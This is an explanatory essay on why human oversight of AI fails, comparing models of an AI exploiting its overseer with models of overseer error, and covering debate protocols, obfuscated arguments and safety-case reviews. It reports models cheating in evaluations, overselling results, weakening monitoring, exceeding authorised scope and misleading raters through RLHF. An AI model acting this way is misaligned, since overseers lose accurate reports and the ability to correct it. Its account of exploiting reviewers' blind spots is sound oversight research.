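# Attacker-Side and Victim-Side Models of Human Error in AI Oversight

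## Human oversight and two ways to explain its failures

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that is someone's job and that succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. But overseers, the people who check, rate or approve what an AI system produces or does, sometimes approve what they should reject.

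There are two broad ways to explain why human oversight fails. An attacker-side model starts from what the AI could gain by misleading the overseer and how well it could do so. A victim-side model starts from the overseer's attention, beliefs, biases, knowledge and working conditions. Both labels are descriptive, and neither is a settled term in the field. "Attacker" need not imply malice or even a plan, and the "victim" need not be the person harmed.

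### Where people judge AI work

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find that human judgement is involved at every stage of making and using a modern AI system, and name five limits on it, including scarce attention. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

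During training, people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. The model learns from these judgments, so it may repeat a rater's mistake with every later user.

People audit the finished model and decide whether the test results justify releasing it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why this is hard. Nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. Testers therefore measure proxies, such as behaviour on honesty tests, and someone has to judge how much the proxies reveal, with no known correct answer to check that judgement against.

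When AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) are in use, people oversee them by approving actions. An agent may stop and ask permission before it does something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent asked by default before running commands or modifying files, which required a lot of clicking. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure is not an error rate, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic nonetheless took it as a sign that manual review can become habitual, and made automated review the default on several plans. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person approving the agent's actions is often the same person who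 wants the task finished, which further complicates oversight.

### Training on approval, and helping the judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. Usually, people rate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model trains against those predictions, because people don't have time to rate every attempt. Approval tracks correctness only where raters can tell good work from bad, so RLHF can also reward bad work that raters mistake for good. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the cost of accuracy, is one familiar result.

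Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the aim as enabling a less capable evaluator to oversee a more capable model. Some methods give the overseer an AI critic that points out flaws. Others split a hard question into smaller ones for a person to check, although Bowkis and colleagues warn that some of these will still require difficult judgement.

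In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so a judge who could not solve the problem alone may still reach the right verdict by following the exchange.

Consultancy is the comparison condition for debate. A single AI argues for one assigned answer, which may be wrong, with no opponent to respond, and the judge decides whether to believe the AI. If judges do better in debate than in consultancy, that is some evidence that having an opponent helps.

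### False approval, and two kinds of error

Suppose a company asks its coding agent to speed up the page where customers view past orders. The agent submits a change of several hundred lines with a tidy summary. The page loads faster and every automated test passes. But one edited line removes the check that customers are viewing their own orders, and no test covers it. The reviewer reads the summary, skims the code, sees that the tests pass and approves the change. Weeks later, customers are reading one another's orders.

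A false approval occurs when an overseer accepts an output that is wrong or harmful. Some studies call it a false positive. The opposite mistake, rejecting sound work, wastes time but usually leaves things as they were. Overall accuracy combines the two mistakes and can hide the more dangerous one. Shi and colleagues had panels of three raters judge detailed plans for AI agents, some of them unsafe. Unassisted panels were right on 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while panels with two forms of AI assistance were right on 81.2% and 84.9%. The assisted panels therefore let through roughly 15 to 19% of the unsafe plans, compared with about 10% without assistance. Accuracy on safe plans was higher with assistance. Shi and colleagues treat the comparison as observational, so the assistance may not be the whole cause.

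It also matters whether an overseer's mistakes repeat. A random error varies from one judgement to the next. If three reviewers work independently and each has a one in five chance of missing the dropped check, a majority will miss it about 10% of the time. With five reviewers, that falls to about 6%. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of question. If nobody on the team knows that the deleted line was a security check, a hundred reviewers are as likely to approve the deletion as one. Among the many systematic errors psychologists have documented, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, mention preferences that shift when someone adds an irrelevant option and numerical estimates that drift towards the first figure people saw. They argue that the same errors distort the ratings developers use to train AI systems.

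A systematic error recurs on the same kinds of questions, so an opponent can find it. A 2025 post by the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes this precise. It models the human as a function H that takes a question and returns an answer, which may vary between occasions. It assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. Even if μ is the mix of questions people normally get and ε is one per cent, trained debaters might steer their exchange so that nearly all the questions reaching the human are among the few that H gets wrong. The human would then be wrong nearly every time, although the assumption still held.

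Average-case performance is performance on ordinary questions, while worst-case performance is performance on the questions an opponent would choose. In its research agenda, UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats a system's remaining failures as randomly distributed, but that in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls where those failures occur.

### One approval, two explanations

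On the attacker-side explanation, something shaped the faulty change to pass review. The agent may have deleted the check intentionally, because its absence was useful, and hidden the deletion in a long edit. Training alone could also have produced the change. If the agent was rewarded whenever reviewers accepted its work, it would have learned to avoid the obvious faults they rejected but not the subtle ones they missed. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure, and expect it to leave behind mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

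The victim-side explanation starts from the reviewer's circumstances. This was the fortieth change since morning, the previous thirty-nine had been fine, and the code was in a language the reviewer rarely writes. Mitchell and colleagues gather research on each of these conditions. They describe approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. They also report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code which passes its tests is correct, an assumption that would be enough by itself to explain the approval.

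Both explanations can be true of the same event, and a little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Sort faults into kinds. Let p(k) be the share of all changes that contain a fault of kind k, and m(k) the chance that the reviewer misses a fault of that kind. Then:

rate of false approvals = sum over all k of p(k) × m(k)

A victim-side model explains m, while an attacker-side model explains p, and in particular why p might be high exactly where m is high.

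In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 changes are faulty. Of these, 180 have conspicuous faults, which the reviewer misses 5% of the time, and 20 have faults like the dropped check, which the reviewer misses 60% of the time. That gives 9 + 12 = 21 false approvals. If training shifts the mix to 100 of each, the total rises to 5 + 60 = 65. False approvals roughly triple, although the agent makes no more mistakes and the reviewer is no more tired. If a lighter workload then halves the miss rate on the subtle faults, the total drops to 35. In practice, p and m probably aren't independent. A reviewer who rarely sees a visible fault has good reason to grow more trusting, which raises m.

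An investigator couldn't tell from the approved change alone how much weight each explanation deserves. They would want to check the agent's training history to see whether rewards for approval had changed the kinds of fault it produces. They would also want to know whether the reviewer misses the same fault in a human colleague's code.

### Three meanings of "exploit"

The claim that an AI "exploited" its overseer is ambiguous, and some of the disagreement about oversight comes from the ambiguity.

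It can mean deliberate deception, in which the AI misleads the overseer to achieve an aim of its own. Bowkis and colleagues use "scheming" for the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, and their argument about undetected errors is meant to hold even if no AI schemes.

It can also mean behaviour that training selected without anyone intending it. The main experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave people a short time, typically three to ten minutes, to decide whether a model's output was correct. Standard RLHF made the outputs more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The rate of false approvals rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task. The paper calls this unintended sophistry, meaning that the developers did not set out to build a misleading model. The results leave open whether the model itself had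 anything like an intention. Whether developers intended the behaviour still matters in practice, because a technique for detecting models deliberately built to mislead did not work on the unintended kind. Judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right, can arise with or without intent.

Finally, it can mean misuse by a third party, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write persuasive messages or an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent will read. In these cases the intent is human, and the problem is largely one for computer security and law. Attacker-side models, in the sense used above, cover deliberate deception and unintended selection by training, but not misuse.

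### Origins in 2018

Both ways of thinking appear in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate. In this game, two agents state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of a very large number of possible lines of argument, but if both agents play well, its outcome is evidence about the rest.

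The theoretical case for debate treats the judge as a fast procedure H that returns yes or no. Alone, the judge can settle only questions q that H(q) answers directly. If one agent may supply an argument x, the judge can also confirm any claim for which some x makes H(q, x) true. If an opponent may then give a reply y, the claim stands if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since it assumes optimal play and a judge who carries out H without error. Whether debate works with people depends on their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they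 regard as an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues' one formal experiment used a machine as judge, a classifier that identified handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels with 59.4% accuracy. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. With random pixels, the classifier's errors were spread somewhat haphazardly across the digits, but when the same classifier judged debates, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. They suspect this happened because agents could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest agent could not show that an area was dark where an 8 would have been bright. Even in this toy setting, having opposing agents choose the pixels lowered the judge's overall error rate and left the remaining errors concentrated where the judge was weakest.

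The paper's worries divide the same way, with some about the judge and others about the agents. People show belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and they may be unable to follow a debate about a proof full of unfamiliar terms. Suggested remedies include majority votes, better selection of judges, and teaching people to judge well. On the agents' side, a capable, misaligned AI might talk a person into something dangerous, and training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues rely mostly on the opposing agent to point out such attempts. They also see that the two sets of worries are connected, because good debaters would probably learn to influence the judge's belief bias. This helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurts otherwise. Later that year, *Scalable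 agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed as an open question whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Wei Dai's post "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", also from 2018, divides the subject by intent. In the first problem, a well-meaning AI corrupts human values by accident. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adjust, or, while trying to help with an ethical question, produce a mistaken argument that is very hard to resist. In the second, AIs that are hostile, or that serve somebody else, try to change what people value. Dai thought the attacker had the easier job because it can check whether the target's values have changed, whereas a defender must first distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how. Dai was writing more about values than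 about verdicts on code, but the accidental case applies directly to a reviewer whose approvals serve as a training signal. One researcher replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when something is wrong. Dai agreed that this often protects people from each other, but doubted that it would protect them against much stronger optimisation.

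## The case for modelling the AI that exploits overseers

The main reason to start by modelling the attacker is that an overseer's record on ordinary work may poorly predict how they will do on work that an AI system has helped to select.

### The selection argument

A capable system influences what its overseer sees. For example, a coding agent decides how to divide a job into changes for the reviewer to read, how long each change is and what the summary mentions.

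Something must then favour outputs that pass, which could be the AI's intent, but training is enough. In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional simulator. It learned the wrong behaviour because that behaviour looked right in the two-dimensional clips that human evaluators watched, and it could have done so without knowing that it had evaluators.

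If both conditions hold, an error rate measured on ordinary cases is not an upper bound on the error rate for the cases the system selects. Suppose a company plants 200 typical bugs in its code and its reviewer finds 190. Five per cent is then a fair estimate of the miss rate for similar bugs, but not for bugs that remain in an agent's work because reviewers tend to miss them.

Selection can turn even random errors into a problem. Suppose a reviewer is equally careful each time but randomly misses a certain fault in 5% of reviews. If an agent submits the faulty change twenty times with cosmetic edits, the chance that at least one submission gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A real reviewer would grow suspicious long before the twentieth submission, but people have little opportunity to do so when a training process generates thousands of attempts and reinforces the ones that pass.

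A claim that oversight makes a system safe needs a worst-case test, in which somebody tries hard to make the oversight fail. Anthropic ran one on its own pre-release audit by building three saboteur models and checking whether the audit would expose them. The automated auditing agent found only one. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the audit would probably detect an overt saboteur. Three models is a small sample, and overt sabotage is the easier kind to find, but the test showed how much the audit depended on a person reading transcripts.

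The ordinary error rate can't rule out a high error rate on selected cases, though it doesn't show that the rate there is high. The gap between the two rates depends on how strongly training or intent selects for approval, and on how many faults the system can produce that would pass review.

### Casting people as dishonest debaters

In 2019, language models could not argue well enough to test debate properly, so Barnes and Christiano's team had people play the debaters. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a question, while the other used whatever means worked to defend a clearly worse answer. A judge without their expertise then tried to pick the correct answer. The team reasoned that if laypeople can't get honest answers out of a physicist who is paid for sounding right, they will struggle to get them out of an AI that knows more physics than anyone.

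Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of concepts. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

The team first showed transcripts to crowd workers, who tended to rush, and then switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour. This may be the project's most telling observation for the attacker-side view, because the failures continued after the team had removed the obvious victim-side causes (haste, low motivation and limited ability). However, it is a judgement from practice rather than a measured rate, because the team had chosen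 fast iteration over statistical comparison.

The team made progress by running debates, looking for ways the dishonest player won, describing each problem precisely, and changing the rules to remove it. In free-form debates, the dishonest player dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered attention away from weak points. Sometimes every claim in the dishonest case was true, but together the claims broke the problem down in a misleading way. The team responded by making the debaters choose one disputed claim and argue only about that, then about one disputed part of it, and so on until the disagreement was narrow enough for the judge to assess.

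The new rules exposed a different weakness. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. No single meaning made the whole argument work, but the debater could rely on whichever one suited the step under challenge. The honest debater could not explain this within the 250-character limit on each argument.

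A list of known biases would have covered part of this. The shifting definition already has a name (the motte-and-bailey fallacy), and a psychologist could have predicted that whoever frames a problem has an advantage. But the iceberg trick depended on the rules as much as on the judge. Debaters can't properly define unfamiliar concepts within a short character limit, and because the honest debater has to be vague too, the judge can't simply penalise vagueness. The weakness also became serious only after the team had fixed the earlier one. Studying judges alone would probably not have revealed it.

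The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since. A dishonest debater must then either commit to one meaning, which exposes the false step, or give inconsistent answers that the honest debater can quote to the judge. In the idealised theory, where debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class believed to be much larger, in which the proof of an answer may be exponentially long.

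### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination did not help when an argument was too big for either debater to understand. Barnes found this while playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest case used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster). Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because without friction its conclusion would permit a perpetual motion machine, but could not identify the faulty step.

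*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains a few flawed steps among a great many sound ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater says that it has prime factors smaller than itself, and can support this with a fast test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. One of these two claims must be false. But an honest debater who could reliably say which one, here and each time the range is subdivided further, could factor RSA-2048, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

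Choosing at random will almost never find the flaw in a long argument. If an argument has 1,024 basic steps, one of them wrong, and each round of debate narrows the dispute to half of what remains, ten rounds of guessing will reach the flaw in one debate out of 1,024 on average. In the rest, the judge examines a sound step.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would fool anyone in practice, since an honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing. Their physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every one, and these looked much like honest arguments. Honest arguments were also long, and in two that they partly wrote out, less than half of the argument already took around 30 steps. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which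 they thought was probably too much to ask.

Here an unbiased judge can assess every step correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. More rest, better training or a larger panel wouldn't help, because the judge is missing information that the honest debater doesn't have either. This is the strongest evidence that a purely victim-side account is incomplete. The problem also greatly reduces what debate can solve in theory. If the debaters can do only a realistic (polynomial) amount of computation, Barnes and Christiano put the limit at MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a short proof that a fast, randomised checker can verify.

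### Prover-estimator debate

The problem arises partly because, under the 2019 rules, an argument stands unless the opponent can show where it fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts that burden. One AI, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until it reaches a question that a person can answer directly. If the prover was right about the direction of the error, it earns more the further off the estimator was.

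Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error there shrinks to about 0.01. Obfuscation stops helping the prover because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator who can keep its average winnings low with only moderately more computation. The computation needed rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so each step can have only a few.

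There is a price, and it falls on honest provers. An estimator can also defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. To win, an honest prover needs an argument that survives small doubts, a condition called stability. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, z′ a version that may contain errors, and M the rule that derives the conclusion from them. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

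probability that M(z′) differs from M(z) ≤ ρ × ε

This must hold for every ε, however the errors are correlated. In one example, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. An ε of 1/4 can therefore overturn it with certainty, so ρ is 4. By the same reasoning, an argument that needs all eight of its subclaims has a ρ of 8.

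The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4, and 1/4,096 when ρ is 8. To detect this payoff, the estimator must be accurate on the same scale, and the computation required grows with the square of the accuracy. Doubling ρ from 4 to 8 therefore multiplies that part of the computation by 256.

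The protocol is safe even when an argument is unstable, but it isn't useful then, because true claims lose along with false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't tell true from false in this case. This is close to the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano started with, though the protocol's mistakes now fall on the safer side. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which was caused by how that preprint defined stability.

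In the faster order page example, the estimator wouldn't have to find the deleted line. No test covers the claim that customers still see only their own orders, so the estimator could give that claim a low probability, and the agent would lose unless it supplied good evidence. Many sound but poorly tested changes would also lose. The proof assumes that the person's answer in the last round is correct, so the guarantee doesn't cover systematic errors in that answer.

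### An assumption in DeepMind's safety case

Developers have begun to publish safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind wrote one to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a misaligned AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and have a basic awareness of its situation. DeepMind's tests indicated that the model fell short.

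In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026), based on about four person-months of work. They concluded that the human-oversight baseline is "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind had labelled the support for it as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short argument by analogy. They also could not tell from the case who would review the model's work, who could stop it or how quickly.

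The reviewers offer two counterexamples that involved no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The reviewers also point out that in one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56% of the time, although they think this test measures persuasion more than stealth.

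These examples undermine DeepMind's premise, but they don't all favour an attacker-side model. Knight Capital and CrowdStrike had no attacker. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and much of what they found was ordinary weakness, including automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. They showed that the safety case gave too little reason to think oversight at DeepMind would work, but they did not show that it would fail.

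Security researchers have taken the attacker's viewpoint further. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) proposes threat modelling for the oversight process itself.

### How often current models mislead evaluators

The best recent evidence comes from *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK's AISI published in July 2026. AISI counts a model as cheating when it pursues a goal by doing something that is against the rules or outside the task. Every model it examined in its cybersecurity tests cheated some of the time. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor that produced them may miss cases.

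Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, though it is not the same as misleading an evaluator, and the models' own accounts of it were unreliable. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. It gave no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of the cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI does not infer deceptive intent, and some of the models may have misunderstood the rules. Its staff also read transcripts by hand and, as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated their published results, though they can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

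Severe cases appear to be rare in everyday use, though the rate depends on the setting. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to grade about 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection of sessions, it found severe overselling of results in 1.8% and severe weakening of review or monitoring in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and zero. A case counted as severe only if it involved serious consequences or flagrant conduct, so these figures exclude milder cases.

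### Objections and replies

One objection is that the attacker-side view presumes abilities that current models may lack. To target a reviewer's blind spots, a model would need to know what they are and produce faults to match. The 2026 figures don't show that models can do this. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suggests that training details matter a great deal. Rates of misbehaviour can also fall quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

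Selection by training, however, needs no such knowledge, as the simulator agent showed. The selection argument is also a reason not to rely on a zero from one test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The argument seems to hold for selection through training, while deliberate targeting of an overseer's weaknesses remains a possibility to test for.

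That reply leads to a second complaint, that worst-case reasoning can justify unlimited caution. If a bad result counts against a system and a good result counts for little, no evidence will ever be enough. Barrett and colleagues come close to this position when they note that safety engineers often demand failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish through behavioural tests alone. They answer that the rigour of a safety case should match how severe the harm could be, how many people and systems are exposed, and how easily someone could contain it. By that standard, a tool that drafts internal memos needs a much less rigorous safety case than an agent with access to production systems.

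Stating how strong an opponent the safeguard must withstand also helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this by measuring the estimator's computation relative to the prover's, and their stability condition shows the downside of caution, which is that some true claims are rejected. This only partly answers the complaint. Barnes and colleagues admitted that even if a debate format withstood every human trickster, it might fail against a superhuman debater, and they had no good way to find out.

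Finally, critics can say that attacker-side testing finds failures without explaining them. This is true of much testing that stops once something breaks. It is less true of the debate work, where the team had to describe each problem precisely before changing the rules, and where the obfuscated arguments problem explains why a careful judge goes wrong. But these explanations concern arguments and rules, so they don't predict which reviewer will approve the faulty change to the order page, or whether the same person would have caught it at nine in the morning.

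## The case for modelling the overseer who errs

Predicting which reviewer will approve a faulty change to an order page, and when, requires a model of the reviewer. Irving and Askell argued for building such models in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). The people whose feedback trains an AI system don't answer every question reliably, so training can go wrong even if the machine learning works. Whether a system ends up safe therefore depends partly on facts about human reasoning, which only experiments with people can establish.

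An overseer can only err relative to some right answer. Irving and Askell take this to be roughly the answer the same person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell admit the idea may not be well defined for real people, whose moral judgements are messy.

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses alike. Debate may therefore help when the judge's ability is above some threshold and do harm when it is below, although they call this only an intuition and note that the threshold could vary from question to question. Majority voting behaves similarly. By Condorcet's jury theorem, it helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If eleven independent reviewers are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right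 only about 25% of the time.

In one informal trial, two debaters who knew theoretical computer science argued over whether two classes of problems are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Two debates prove very little, but the remedy came from finding out what the judge believed and didn't require studying the liar.

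Irving and Askell hoped that good judges would be like good forecasters. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, year after year. It also found that brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later. If judging works the same way, developers could find or train "superjudges". That depends on whether skill at judging arguments carries over from one subject to another, which Irving and Askell left as an open question.

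### Five limits on human supervision

Voudouris and colleagues published the fullest recent statement of the position, *AI alignment is a human problem*, in May 2026. Social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe for people to delegate work to each other. AI systems work without those constraints, faster and less transparently, so more depends on the judgement of whoever supervises them. Voudouris and colleagues think researchers have barely examined that judgement, and they name five limits on it.

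First, human judgement is biased and sensitive to context. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving some applicants white-sounding names and others African American-sounding names. The name alone significantly changed the chance of a response. If those employers rated the output of an AI recruiting tool, the tool would learn the same preference, and no single rating would look like a mistake.

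People also disagree about values. Irving and Askell use the trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Whether the right thing is to return at least half may depend on the community. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes the common assumption that a reward function can represent what a person values, partly because some values have no common scale. Suppose three raters think a chatbot should tell a grieving user a blunt truth and two think it shouldn't. Training on the majority view treats the other two as mistaken, when they may only have different values. Irving and Askell would want the AI to recognise the disagreement and either choose something reasonable on both views or leave the matter to further human deliberation.

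Attention and throughput are limited too. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training a very capable system would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models the person giving feedback as a two-stage communication channel. Information about what the person values passes first through their limited capacity to think about the case, then through their ability to express the result. The second stage can be narrow, since a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely. If users approve 97% of an agent's requests, as Anthropic reported, each verdict carries at most about 0.2 bits.

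Limited counterfactual reasoning is people's difficulty in working out what would happen if circumstances were different. The reviewer of the order page sees it load correctly for a customer viewing their own orders. The reviewer would notice the fault only by asking what would happen if the customer requested somebody else's orders, and nothing on the screen prompts that question. Auditors have a harder version of the same problem because they must judge what a model would do in situations nobody has yet put it in.

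Finally, people can verify only what they know enough to check. In another of Irving and Askell's examples, deciding whether an injury resulted from malpractice can require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. More time may not help much with such questions, though it would probably help a hurried reviewer. Neither time nor expertise would settle a disagreement about values.

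### What UK AISI wants to find out

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda proposes experiments on several of these limits. It describes a model with more knowledge than its human raters, who may have help from weaker AI assistants. The task is mechanism design, which means setting rules under which imperfect judgements still produce a good training signal. The agenda assumes that each output has a quality somebody could in principle know, so this part of it does not cover contested values.

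One proposal gives more weight to more confident reviewers. Suppose two reviewers approve a code change with 55% confidence and a third rejects it with 95% confidence. A simple majority vote would approve it. But if the confidence figures are accurate and the reviewers work independently, the third reviewer's evidence is much stronger than the other two's combined, and rejecting the change is the right decision. This method works only if people are less sure when they are wrong. They won't be if the change deletes a security check and none of them knows that the deleted line was one.

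UK AISI also asks whether raters should discuss a case before rating it, and how long they should spend, since more time per rating means fewer ratings. In theory, people should decide quickly both when a choice is very easy and when it is so hard that further thought won't help, but it is unclear whether they do this when judging AI. People can often tell from tone or confidence whether a human expert is trustworthy, even if they lack the expertise themselves. Similar cues might exist for AI systems, but training on approval could make them less reliable, since standard RLHF has made wrong answers more convincing.

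In its agenda, UK AISI also asks for trials of oversight methods with human participants. Nobody had tried prover-estimator debate with people when the agenda was written. Cross-examination is hard to reproduce with people because a human debater can't forget what has just happened in the debate. UK AISI also wants to know how auditors cope with unfamiliar code, and with a stream of work that is nearly all fine.

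### Measuring an overseer

A company that wants to improve its reviewers first needs to know why they make mistakes. An error rate combines how well reviewers can tell faulty work from sound work with how willing they are to object. Signal detection theory measures the two separately.

The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Faulty outputs arouse more of it on average, but suspicion varies, so some sound outputs look worse than some faulty ones. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Let H be the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and F the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. (This H is a rate, unlike the function H in the earlier discussion of debate.) The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

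d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The quantity d′ ("d-prime") is how much more suspicion faulty outputs arouse than sound ones on average, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell the two apart. The quantity c is the position of the reviewer's threshold for objecting. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two averages, and positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object.

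Suppose Mina flags 84% of faulty changes and 16% of sound ones. Her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and her c is 0. Joel flags 50% of faulty changes and 2.3% of sound ones. Since z(2.3%) is about −2, his d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2 and his c is 1. Joel discriminates as well as Mina, although he misses about three times as many faults. Ruth also flags 50% of faulty changes, but she flags 31% of sound ones. The table shows what each would do with 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty.

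| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Faults missed | Sound changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 3 | 157 |
| Joel | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 23 |
| Ruth | 50% | 31% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 304 |

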